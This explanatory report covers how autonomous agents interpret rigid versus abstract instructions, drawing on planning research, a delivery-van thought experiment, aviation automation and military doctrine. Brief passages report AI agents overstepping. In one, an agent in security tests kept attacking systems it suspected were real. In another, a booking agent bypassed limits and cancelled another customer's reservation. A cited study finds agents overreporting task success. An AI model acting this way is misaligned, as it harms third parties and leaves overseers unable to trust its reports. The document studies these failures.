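# How autonomous agents should interpret instructions in situations nobody anticipated

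## What is the difference between a rigid and an abstract instruction?

A rigid instruction specifies the actions to perform, in order. An abstract instruction specifies a result or purpose and leaves the recipient to work out the actions. Both can produce the same behaviour as long as the situation is what the person giving the instruction expected. They lead to different behaviour when something changes that nobody planned for, such as a road closing or a customer turning out to have paid already.

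The receiver of an instruction is an agent, a system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions and performs them. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes AI agents as systems that people give a goal and then leave to work out how to reach it. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) puts more weight on learning. In its account, designers supply objectives, rewards, penalties and constraints, and the agent learns for itself how to act across a wide range of situations. The instruction giver is the person or organisation whose words the agent should carry out.

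A single speaker will mix levels of abstraction without noticing. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) cites an expert forklift operator who told a trainee both "Grab a pallet" and "Tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) uses the same contrast in its instructions for simulated household robots. A fine-grained instruction tells the robot to move toward the soap if it is neither at the soap nor holding it, while a high-level one mentions little except the intended end result.

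A robot usually carries out an instruction using a planner, software that works out a series of steps toward a goal. Many planners need the goal in numerical form, so they use a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Arumugam and colleagues built a robot system that works this way. It turned "Take the block to the blue room" into a condition that holds once the block is in whichever room is blue, and the planner found the movements. Earlier systems translated sentences directly into fixed sequences of movements, which made them brittle in unpredictable environments because a fixed sequence can't adjust to unexpected events. A planner that uses a reward function can instead produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation in its model of the world, so a robot that goes off course still has an action to take.

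A language-model agent, by contrast, receives its instruction as an ordinary sentence. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and it acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or a robot's skills. No engineer has to convert the instruction into a score first. This is convenient, but it also means that the instruction is interpreted inside the model, where nobody can easily inspect the process.

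### A van, a parcel and a closed street

Suppose a pharmacy sends out a driverless delivery van. The pharmacist could give it any one of these instructions:

- the route instruction: "Drive 200 metres, turn left into Mill Street, stop at number 12."
- the delivery instruction: "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street."
- the medicine instruction: "Make sure the patient at number 12 has this medicine by noon."

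That morning a road crew has closed Mill Street, and the pharmacist does not know.

With the route instruction, the van can drive its 200 metres, but the instruction doesn't cover what to do next. The van could infer a destination from the mention of number 12 and look for another way in. But the pharmacist may have had a reason for choosing this route, such as a low bridge on the alternative, and has not approved a different one. The van also doesn't know that someone is waiting for what it is carrying. It has to guess whether to wait, go round or turn back, with almost no information to go on.

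The delivery instruction leaves the route open, so the van can approach from the far end of the street, or stop round the corner if somebody can carry the parcel the last few metres. But the van has to guess whether leaving the parcel on the doorstep or with a neighbour counts as delivery. The pharmacist also didn't specify a time, so the van could return to the depot and try again the next morning, and it would have followed the instruction faithfully even though the patient had missed a dose.

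The medicine instruction supplies the missing facts. The van can rank its options, since a long detour that ends at 11:50 is better than a short wait that ends at 12:30. It can also consider steps that don't involve driving, such as phoning the patient to meet it at the barrier, or warning the pharmacy while a cyclist could still take a second packet. But the guesses it still has to make are larger. It has to guess whether it may hand the medicine to a neighbour, which would reveal that the patient is ill, how much it may spend, and whether it may drive through the closed road if the road looks passable. "Make sure" could seem to allow a lot, and the pharmacist almost certainly did not mean it to.

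Replacing the route instruction with the medicine instruction moves decisions from the pharmacist to the van, which must then choose a road and settle what counts as delivery. The pharmacist chose the road in advance, without knowing about the closure. The van can see the barrier but knows much less about pharmacies and patients. Which of them should decide depends largely on who knows more about the matter in question and how much harm a mistake would do.

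Companies that write general rules for language models also hand decisions to the model, on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) objects that a rule book containing only "be helpful and safe" would leave "all these decisions to the model", with no text for people to debate or revise. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, clear rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to spot, but applying them rigidly may defeat their goal in situations their writers did not foresee. Judgement can adapt to such situations, but it is less predictable and harder to check. Anthropic generally prefers judgement and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be severe or manipulation is likely.

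A detailed instruction can still be incomplete. David Chapman, who wrote his doctoral thesis on a program that took instructions while playing a video game, notes on his website Meaningness that a recipe for salted aubergine doesn't explain how to pick up each slice or what to do after dropping one. A computer program does have to specify everything, and he thinks the habit of comparing programs to recipes has misled people about what following an instruction involves. Even a very concrete command can leave out the most important detail. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, a 2026 paper on robots that accept commands at several levels, notes that a robot told only to move to the right and grasp may reach for the wrong object.

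The usual term for such a gap is underspecification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its content, together with the available context, does not single out one intended course of action. By that definition, a clear instruction can become underspecified when circumstances change. For example, "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street" may no longer single out one course of action if roadworks close the street.

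An instruction's level of abstraction is how much it leaves the agent to work out, and its binding force is how strictly the agent must follow it. The two vary independently, so a rigid instruction need not be strict. The pharmacist, for example, may not care about the 200 metres but care a great deal about noon.

### Two ways to fail

A literal reading carries out the words of an instruction whether or not the assumptions behind them still hold. For example, a van might wait at the barrier until evening with its left indicator on, which defeats the purpose of the instruction. A purposive reading uses the reason for an instruction to decide what it requires in the present case. An agent takes this too far when it departs from words that the instruction giver meant to be binding. A van that pushes the barrier aside because a patient is waiting serves the purpose of its instruction but breaks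 a rule that nobody authorised it to break.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how a literal reading can fail. A checkout page keeps timing out, and the user asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The logs already show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so an agent that adds the retry as written charges customers twice. The researchers also studied 100 recorded exchanges between users and coding agents, and found that 56 per cent of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later additions from the project, but it would have needed to hear from the user about the rest, even if it read the instruction for its purpose.

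Zhu reports a more serious case from Anthropic's security tests. The agents had been told they were in a simulation, but they had access to real systems by mistake. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking them.

Agents also overstep in everyday tasks. Zhu describes an Australian user who asked a personal assistant program to book gym classes. The agent discovered that the booking software did not enforce the limits it displayed, and booked further ahead than they allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled another member's reservation. This case is hard to classify because the agent followed the user's words literally but overrode the gym's limits and another customer's booking, neither of which the user had mentioned.

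*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of overstepping, acting on the wrong target and doing more than the task called for. The van would make the first mistake if it delivered to 12 Mill Lane, the wrong house, and the second if it delivered to the right house but also cancelled the patient's other orders. Across 69 families of software-operations tasks, the study varies how clearly an instruction identifies its goal and its target, while keeping the environment and the correct safe action the same. Unclear targets accounted for most of the wrong-target errors, which suggests that some apparent disobedience is a bad guess about what a phrase refers to.

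Developers' guidelines for their models warn against both failures. Anthropic asks that Claude read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be hoping for several, whereas someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to consider the intent behind the wording, but forbids it to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. For example, the model may advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer but may not message the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI also requires the agent to stay within the scope of action agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. These guidelines describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them.

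Chapman is more willing to interpret instructions by their purpose. In his video recordings of people playing a game with an adviser beside them, players who hear "Turn left!" while facing a wall wait for the next junction. One player reached the junction, came under fire from the right, and dealt with the attacker before turning. Chapman concludes that the phrase means "Turn left when it makes sense to do so", and that every instruction carries the same unstated condition. This seems right for advice between players who share a goal. It is too broad as a general rule for agents, because some instructions are meant for situations in which breaking them looks sensible. For example, a pharmacist may tell a delivery van to hand medicine only to the patient because a helpful neighbour might offer to take it.

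### Interpretation, ability and motive

At half past twelve the van is still on the wrong side of the barrier and the patient has no medicine. This outcome could have any of three causes, and clearer wording would help only with the first. The van may have misinterpreted the pharmacist's instruction by treating "by noon" as a preference. It may have interpreted the deadline correctly but lacked a map good enough to show the back lane, which is a limit of ability. Or it may have interpreted the deadline correctly and had the lane on its map, but stayed put because its reward function scores saved battery charge above finished deliveries. That is a matter of motive, meaning only what the van's choices aim at.

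Writers on AI disagree about whether misreading an instruction is a failure of alignment or of competence. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant that tries hard but mistakes the operator's wishes still counts as aligned, so he groups misinterpretation with lack of knowledge and skill. OpenAI's *Model Spec* instead classes misunderstanding as a type of misaligned goal, giving the example of a model that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It treats execution errors separately, as when a model understands the task but gets a medication dosage wrong. A well-meaning and capable agent can still misread its instructions, and treating interpretation as a separate question avoids having to choose between these classifications.

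An experiment by Liu and colleagues partly separates interpretation from ability and effort. They built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements, and gave models either the full specification or the partial instruction of a user who did not know all five. The project files and checks were identical in both conditions. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. Success under the full specification shows that a model could do the work and did try when told everything, so the drop must have another cause. The researchers traced most failures to poor use of evidence. Agents repaired the reported fault but missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that contained the answer.

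The size of the fall needs careful interpretation, because a model succeeded only if it met all five requirements, and the partial instruction covered at most two of them and none in 39 per cent of the tasks. An agent that followed the instruction literally was therefore bound to fail. Finding an unstated requirement in a payment log also takes investigative skill, so the test does not completely separate interpretation from ability. Models prompted to treat the instruction as evidence met more of the requirements than models prompted to treat it as the complete specification, by 16 to 34 points, but they still did much worse than they did with full information.

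An agent can also fail simply because it lacks the ability to do what it was told. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes an "understanding–execution gap", in which an agent grasps the required order of steps but carries them out wrongly. Across seven language models, agents claimed to have completed their tasks 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than the official checks passed them. A pharmacist who relied on the van's own report would often not learn that anything had gone wrong, let alone whether the van had misread the instruction or carried it out wrongly.

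## Why does literal execution fail when circumstances change?

A literal reading works as long as every condition the instruction depends on holds, but no one giving an instruction can list all of those conditions. The pharmacist's route instruction depends on Mill Street being open, the van having a charged battery, the depot gate opening, the council not having renumbered the houses, and many other things.

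John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His example was the rule that a boat can be used to cross a river. For a rowing boat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding enough of these qualifications makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of more.

McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper, uses an old puzzle to illustrate the problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a man who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but the man points out that it doesn't rule one out either. If the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, he proposes a helicopter.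 When he hears the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him "an inventive dunce", and he could find another proposal or objection after any finite set of amendments.

McCarthy's proposed answer was circumscription, a form of reasoning that assumes the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. If the facts don't imply that something prevents a boat from crossing a river, the reasoner concludes that it can cross. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because new information, such as the fact that the boat has a leak, can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy considered using probabilities instead, but observed that people settle on the normal interpretation before they have even thought of an obstacle such as a sea monster, let alone estimated how likely it is. He also thought that someone solving a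 puzzle can treat the assumption of no further obstacles as settled, but someone at a real river should treat it as a conjecture.

Literal execution treats the assumptions behind an instruction as settled. A pharmacist who sends a van to Mill Street by a set route reasonably assumes that nothing unusual will happen on the way. A van that follows the route literally keeps acting on that assumption even after its cameras have recorded a barrier, because nothing in its procedure checks the assumption against what the cameras detect.

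Economists have reached a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible future. No real contract does this, because the parties can't foresee every possibility and bargaining over the unlikely ones would cost more than it saved. A pharmacy's agreement with a courier firm might cover snow and strikes but omit a burst water main. Much of the economic theory of incomplete contracts concerns who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. McCarthy's problem is about what must be true for an action to work, while the economists' is about what people have agreed. The parties to a contract can also often renegotiate or wait for a court to rule, but a van in traffic has to do something in the meantime, even if it only stops.

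### Plans as programs and plans as communication

How much an unlisted condition matters depends on what the agent does with its instructions. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) contrasts two views of plans. On the plan-as-program view, a planner works out a sequence of actions and a simple mechanism, the executive, performs them. The paper summarizes this arrangement as "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb": the executive adds no knowledge of its own, doesn't substitute or rearrange steps, and checks only the conditions the planner specified. If it gets into trouble, it hands control back to the planner.

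An agent that makes a plan and then executes it literally probably wouldn't work outside simple simulated worlds. Chapman proved that this kind of planning runs into severe computational limits, which get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. The world also changes while the agent carries out its plan. If an agent is going to the kitchen to fetch a pen, a closed kitchen door is a contingency, and a planner that thinks of it can add a branch to the plan. A pen lying on a desk just outside the kitchen is an opportunity, which is harder to plan for because nothing goes wrong if the agent walks past it. Some actions are also rarely sensible even though they violate no stated condition, such as putting trousers on over shoes.

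Literal execution also requires a very detailed plan, because an executive with no knowledge of its own needs everything spelled out. A planner can shorten the plan by using subplans that each guarantee a particular result, but whoever writes a subplan must then make its guarantee hold in all circumstances, which brings back the qualification problem. The executive must also work out which objects the plan refers to. This is easy if every object has a bar code, but much harder with suitcases at an airport or turnings off a main road.

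On the plan-as-communication view, an agent uses a plan the way people use spoken directions. The plan is one of several resources for deciding what to do next, and the agent has to keep working out how it applies. Agre tested this with the three-block walk from his Boston flat to the subway. Three people who didn't know the area all found the station from a single sentence of directions. The sentence mentioned Essex Street, and although the walkers were bothered to find no sign for it near the crossing, they crossed correctly. "Left up the hill" was clear because only one hill was visible from that corner. The directions also left out a detour round a fence and everything the walkers already knew about crossing roads. Three walkers on one route are weak evidence for a general theory of plans, but the example shows how much people add to an ordinary instruction when they follow it.

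When Chapman's video-game players heard "Turn left!" in front of a wall, they waited for a junction. An agent that treated the instruction as a command to turn at once would have walked the character into the wall. Another player on the tapes went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. Agre and Chapman add that when there is no left turn but an obvious right one, the player may assume that the adviser said the wrong word and turn right without comment. In another game, a player said "Don't go below that line", because monsters would pour round the corner of a wall at anyone who did. Nobody withdrew that instruction, so an agent that followed it literally would have stayed above the line for the rest of the game. The players all went below the line eventually, because they understood that it was time to attack the monsters.

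These were skilled players looking at the same screen, and an adviser who was misunderstood could shout again a second later, whereas a pharmacist and a van share far less. The tapes are also evidence about people, and in 1988 Agre and Chapman had no machine that could do the same. Their program Pengi played a video game without using plans, and they admitted that it regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't prepared it for. Chapman's later program, Sonja, did take instructions, and according to Meaningness it could report that it had no knife when told to use one.

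Chapman does think that some procedures should be followed regardless of circumstances. Someone factoring a polynomial must ignore the setting and the reason for the exercise, and he argues that formal methods get much of their power from ignoring such details. Literal execution suits tasks like this, where everything relevant is fixed before the work begins, but when someone delivers medicine across a town, relevant circumstances can change along the way.

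### How small risks add up

Unstated conditions matter more in long tasks because each step is another chance for one of them to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has fifty steps and that at each step there is a 98 per cent chance that all the unstated conditions hold. If the agent executes literally and any failure ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent.

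Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine failures in ten. The chance of an unrepaired failure at each step falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of completing all fifty steps rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and rates of repair.

| Steps in the task | No failures repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
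| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

An instruction giver could also have a 90 per cent chance of completing fifty steps without any repair, by making each step 99.8 per cent reliable. That would mean anticipating nine-tenths of the surprises, which looks hopeless given McCarthy's example of the dunce. Noticing a problem when it happens is usually easier than predicting it.

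The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but conditions often fail together, as when one storm closes several streets. If each step keeps its 98 per cent chance, this clustering improves the literal agent's odds, because the failures are concentrated in fewer journeys. In the extreme case where all fifty conditions hold or fail together, the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time. But clustering can also make repair harder, since a storm that blocks the usual road may block the detour as well. The calculation also assumes that a repair puts the agent back exactly where it would have been, with no loss of time.

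### How Shakey skipped and repeated steps

More than fifty years ago, roboticists built a system for noticing and repairing failures. Researchers at SRI in California worked from 1966 to 1972 on Shakey, a mobile robot with a limited ability to perceive its surroundings (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). A program called STRIPS made Shakey's plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described the first version of PLANEX, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a more flexible one.

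STRIPS represented each action by three lists: what must be true before the action, what the action makes true, and what it makes false. Suppose the robot is in room 1 and must bring in a box from room 2. STRIPS finds a two-step plan in which the robot goes through the door into room 2 and then pushes the box through the door into room 1.

Making a new plan after every step would have helped PLANEX avoid many problems, but planning was too slow. STRIPS took more than twelve minutes to find one seven-step plan. The researchers instead stored each plan in a grid called a triangle table, with a row and a column for each action and an extra row at the bottom for the goal. Each action's column lists the facts the action makes true. If a later action makes a fact false, the fact is left out of the rows below that action. An extra column on the left lists the facts the plan needs from the starting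 situation.

The table lets PLANEX work out what the plan requires from any step onward. For step 2, for example, it takes the rectangle of cells from row 2 to the bottom of the table and from the left-hand column to the column for step 1. The facts marked in that rectangle, which the paper calls a kernel, are those that the remaining steps and the goal need but the remaining steps won't produce. If they are all true now, the robot can carry on from step 2, however it got there.

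Before the system stored a plan, a separate procedure replaced the particular rooms and doors in it with variables wherever the plan would still work, and PLANEX used this generalized version. For the box task, PLANEX's checks come to this, in order:

| Condition | What the robot does if it holds |
|---|---|
| The box is in room 1. | It stops, because the task is finished. |
| The robot is in the same room as the box, and a door leads from there to room 1. | It pushes the box into room 1. |
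| The box is in a room with a door to room 1, and the robot is in a room next to the box's room. | It goes to the room with the box. |
| None of these holds. | PLANEX asks STRIPS for a new plan. |

PLANEX starts with the condition closest to the goal and works backwards until it finds one that is true. The robot performs one action, and PLANEX repeats the checks. If someone has already moved the box into room 1, the robot skips both steps. If the box slips off the push bar and stays in room 2, the condition for pushing still holds and the robot pushes again. If someone has taken the box to a third room that has no door to room 1, no condition holds and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

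Fikes and colleagues tried this on 1972 equipment, in a test area with seven rooms and eight doors. In one run, the robot had to go through a second room into a third. In the second room, it found a box blocking the door ahead, much like the closed street in the Mill Street example. The plan did not specify a particular door, so PLANEX could reuse the first part of the plan and send the robot through a fourth room to the target.

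Execution monitoring means checking during a task that the conditions each step relies on still hold. It avoids part of the qualification problem, which is that an action can fail for endless reasons, because the results a plan depends on are few enough to list. For example, PLANEX can check whether the box has arrived without a list of every reason why a push might fail.

The action descriptions limit what triangle tables can repair, because PLANEX monitors only the effects that somebody wrote into them. If the robot scratches the floor or knocks over a lamp while pushing the box, and the plan doesn't refer to either, every check still passes. If an action never produces its listed effect, for some reason missing from its description, PLANEX may keep repeating the action because the same condition remains true. Fikes and colleagues wanted a system that would correct the faulty description,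 but they had no method for doing so.

PLANEX also cannot check whether the goal still makes sense, because it judges every other condition by whether the plan can still reach that goal. A delivery van might use a triangle table to carry out the instruction "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street", where the parcel contains medicine for a patient whom an ambulance took to hospital that morning. Because the parcel is not yet at number 12, the van keeps going, finds a way round roadworks and leaves the medicine at an empty house. Better monitoring would only make it more certain to get there. Writing the goal as "the patient has this medicine" would account for the patient's move to hospital, but not for a doctor having changed the prescription an hour ago.

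Agre and Chapman criticized more broadly systems that replan when they get into trouble, comparing this to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. The comparison is a little unfair to PLANEX, which ran its checks after every action and took advantage of good luck as well as recovering from bad. But PLANEX could only use luck that made one of its listed conditions true, and the pen on the desk outside the kitchen might not have been on any list. Nilsson still thought the idea behind PLANEX was worth developing thirteen years later, and *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed building a general programming language for robots around it.

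### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and caught fire. Two of the seventy people on board died. The aircraft had no mechanical fault. Its automatic systems followed their designers' rules exactly, but those rules were poorly suited to that landing.

An airliner slows down after landing in three ways. Ground spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to remove lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes slow the wheels. Fully deploying the spoilers or reversers in the air could make an aircraft fall or go out of control, so Airbus designed the A320 to block both until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground, even if the pilots had already selected them.

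No instrument directly measures whether a plane has landed, so the designers inferred it from other measurements. The reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. The spoilers would extend under the same condition, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes would work only once the wheels reached 80 per cent of a computed reference speed. The pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. On an ordinary landing, all these conditions are met within moments of touchdown.

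Before this landing, controllers had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added speed for safety, as their airline's manual allowed. A weather front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft had a tailwind well above its 10-knot limit. To counter a crosswind, the pilots landed with the right wing low. The right main gear touched the runway 770 metres past its threshold, and the nose wheel followed three seconds later. The pilots selected full reverse thrust at about 1,110 metres, but nothing happened. The left main gear did not register contact until 1,525 metres, nine seconds after the right. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

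In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996), an aeronautical engineer with past connections to Airbus, calculated why the conditions took so long to be met. Leyman estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still producing 49.5 tonnes of lift. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, but compressing both shock absorbers took more than 12. Even a level touchdown would have delayed braking by about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers earlier, but the runway was flooded and the tyres were worn. By Leyman's account, the tyres slid on a film of water and never reached the required speed.

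Either of two conditions could therefore trigger the spoilers, but the same weather front undermined both. Its wind led to the fast, tilted touchdown, and its rain stopped the wheels from gripping. Anyone who treated the conditions as independent would have badly overestimated the protection they gave.

Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after the windshear warning. They found that the crew had continued a landing they could still have abandoned. They also listed the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual as factors that had affected the crew's actions. Leyman found several changes that would each have kept the aircraft on the runway. If one main gear and the nose wheel had been enough to release the spoilers and reversers, as on the larger A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped between 2,510 and 2,745 metres from the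 threshold, depending on whether the tyres still slid on the water. If the crew had kept within the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, it would have stopped in 2,225 metres. He concluded that singling out one cause was not useful.

The A320's lock on its spoilers and reversers exists for occasions when pilots wrongly believe that they have landed. The Warsaw crew could feel the wheels on the ground and knew what braking was for, but even they thought that both main gears were down when only one was. A looser condition would have helped on this landing, but it would also have created more ways to deploy the spoilers or reversers too early on another.

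The original condition also depended on an instruction to pilots that the braking system had no access to. Leyman calculated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left 3. At Warsaw the aircraft was 29 knots too fast as it came over the runway.

Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa responded by recommending less than full flap in extreme weather. He also heard that Airbus added logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown but leaves enough for the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away. The aircraft still follows a fixed rule, but it is now less dangerous if the system registers a touchdown too early.

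## What kinds of instruction are there?

Five levels of abstraction cover most of what a pharmacist might tell a delivery van:

- A movement instruction names a single action, such as "Turn left."
- A subtask instruction names a short piece of work made up of several movements, such as "Park outside number 12."
- A goal instruction names a result and leaves the method open, such as "Deliver this parcel to 12 Mill Street."
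- A purpose instruction states what the result is for, such as "Make sure the patient at number 12 has this medicine by noon."
- A standing policy covers many tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, such as "Put urgent medicines ahead of routine ones."

The boundaries are not sharp. "Park outside number 12" is a subtask for the pharmacist but a goal for the software that turns the wheels. An instruction can also be concrete even if it lasts for years. "Sound the horn before reversing" applies to every trip but leaves almost nothing to work out, so it belongs with the movements. A standing policy comes at the top because the van must work out what the policy requires in tasks the pharmacist has never described.

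### How strictly an instruction binds

Instructions also differ in how binding they are, regardless of how abstract they are. A hard constraint is a requirement that an agent may not give up for anything else, while a soft constraint is one that it may give up for something that matters more. "Never endanger a pedestrian" is abstract, because it doesn't say which manoeuvres are dangerous, but it is a hard constraint, so an autonomous delivery van may not break it to deliver faster or for any other reason. "Stop roughly here" is concrete but soft, so the van may stop three metres further on to avoid a puddle.

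The table below, which is original to this report, combines the two dimensions. Its two columns are the ends of a scale.

| Level of abstraction | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | "Stop at the white line." | "Stop roughly here." |
| Subtask | "Lock the hatch before driving off." | "Park close to the door." |
| Goal | "Hand this parcel to the patient and nobody else." | "Bring back the empty crates if you have room." |
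| Purpose | "Make sure the patient has this medicine by noon." | "Save the patient a trip to the shop." |
| Standing policy | "Never endanger a pedestrian." | "Keep energy costs down." |

Wording alone often doesn't show which column an instruction belongs in. The noon deadline is strict if the parcel contains insulin, but it may be fairly loose if it contains hay fever tablets.

An agent can't tell how strictly to follow an instruction from its level of abstraction either. If a van assumed that more abstract instructions always take priority, it might leave the hatch unlocked to save time for a waiting patient, and a passer-by could take someone else's medicine. If it assumed that detailed instructions are always strict, it would wait at the barrier because the pharmacist had named the street.

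Suppose the pharmacist tells the van that the route is loose, but the deadline, the handover to the patient and pedestrian safety are strict. When the van finds Mill Street closed, it may leave the planned route, but it may not give the parcel to a neighbour or push through the road crew. It can still try the back lane, or phone the patient and ask them to meet it at the barrier. If neither will work by noon, the van can't follow all its strict instructions, and the table doesn't show which one it should break.

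### Delegation to unmanned vehicles

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes five ways for a human supervisor to direct unmanned military vehicles, and gives the subordinate a duty for each:

- Given a goal, the subordinate achieves it by any means available, or reports that it can't.
- Given a plan, it follows the plan if possible, regardless of the outcome, or reports that it can't.
- Given a constraint, it avoids the actions or states that the supervisor has ruled out, or reports that it can't.
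- Given a stipulation, it includes a particular action or state in its work, or reports that it can't.
- Given a policy, which says how valuable different outcomes are, it tries to achieve the most value.

A supervisor can combine these kinds of instruction. One of Miller's prototypes, Playbook, works like a sports coach's book of plays. The operator might choose a mission called "Airfield Denial". The software already includes the steps of flying in, attacking and flying out, so the operator only has to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Those five selections could be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The operator could also specify finer details, such as altitude limits on take-off. If the target was too far away for the available fuel, the planner would report the problem.

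A second prototype used policies to share out space on a battlefield communications network. A commander might assign an importance of 0.2 to requests for weather information, but 0.8 to a reconnaissance team's requests for weather information from a particular satellite. The software checked the commander's policies in order, typically from most specific to least, and used the first that matched the request.

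Miller recommends policies for circumstances that supervisors can't anticipate, but a policy can only depend on features its writer thought to include. In his example, a catch-all statement gives an importance of 0.1 to any request that no other statement matches. An urgent request of a completely new kind could therefore end up at the back of the queue.

This scheme covers levels of abstraction well but mostly ignores how binding an instruction is. For goals, plans, constraints and stipulations alike, the agent's duty is essentially to comply if it can and report if it can't. That may be enough for a preferred waypoint, but a van that can't continue without endangering a pedestrian has to stop, whether or not anyone receives its report. "By any means available" is also too broad for a medicine delivery unless the pharmacist adds constraints. Miller had built only parts of the scheme, in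 separate systems, and had not yet rigorously tested whether they improved performance.

### Commander's intent

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to issue mission orders, which emphasise the results to achieve rather than the method. Each order includes the commander's intent, a brief statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates can use it to decide what to do when the plan fails and nobody can send new orders.

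The approach comes from nineteenth-century Prussia, where military reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. American regulations similarly advised in 1905 that an order should stress the objective and leave the means open if it would take a long time to arrive or its writer couldn't foresee the circumstances.

A mission order can still contain strict details. The U.S. Army gives the example of an air assault, in which the flight and landing need precise timing but the ground movements afterwards need less direction. A pharmacist could likewise fix when a nurse will meet the van and leave the route open.

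Under this doctrine, subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they then contact the commander and recommend a new course of action. If they can't make contact, or waiting would lose an opportunity, they must depart from the orders and act within the commander's intent. Under Miller's duty to follow a plan, a van at the closed street would report that it was stuck, whereas a van that followed the army's doctrine and had lost contact with the pharmacy would try the back lane and report afterwards.

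The U.S. Army illustrates good practice with an exchange of letters from April 1864, during the American Civil War. Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up General Johnston's army, get as far as he could into enemy territory and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as soon as possible. Sherman sent a plan and said he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. The reply let Grant check that Sherman had understood the purpose before the campaign began. A van could allow a similar check by telling the pharmacist, before it left the depot, what it would do if it found the street closed.

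Mission command depends on conditions that are hard to create. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and expects soldiers to build them through shared training and experience. Even then, practice can fall short of doctrine. In the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Townsend admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

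The doctrine also reflects the danger of delay in war. Under an American field manual from 1941, inaction deserved harsher censure than an error of judgement. A pharmacy would usually lose less from a pause and more from a bold mistake.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what counts as a breach, as in "Do not exceed 30 km/h outside a school." A standard names a quality, such as reasonableness, and leaves people to judge what it requires in each case, as in "Drive at a reasonable speed outside a school." With a rule, the legislator makes the main decision before knowing the facts. With a standard, the driver decides on the spot, and a court may review that decision later.

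Rules and standards differ in how abstract they are, but a standard can be just as binding as a rule. A driver can face the same penalty for driving at an unreasonable speed as for breaking the speed limit.

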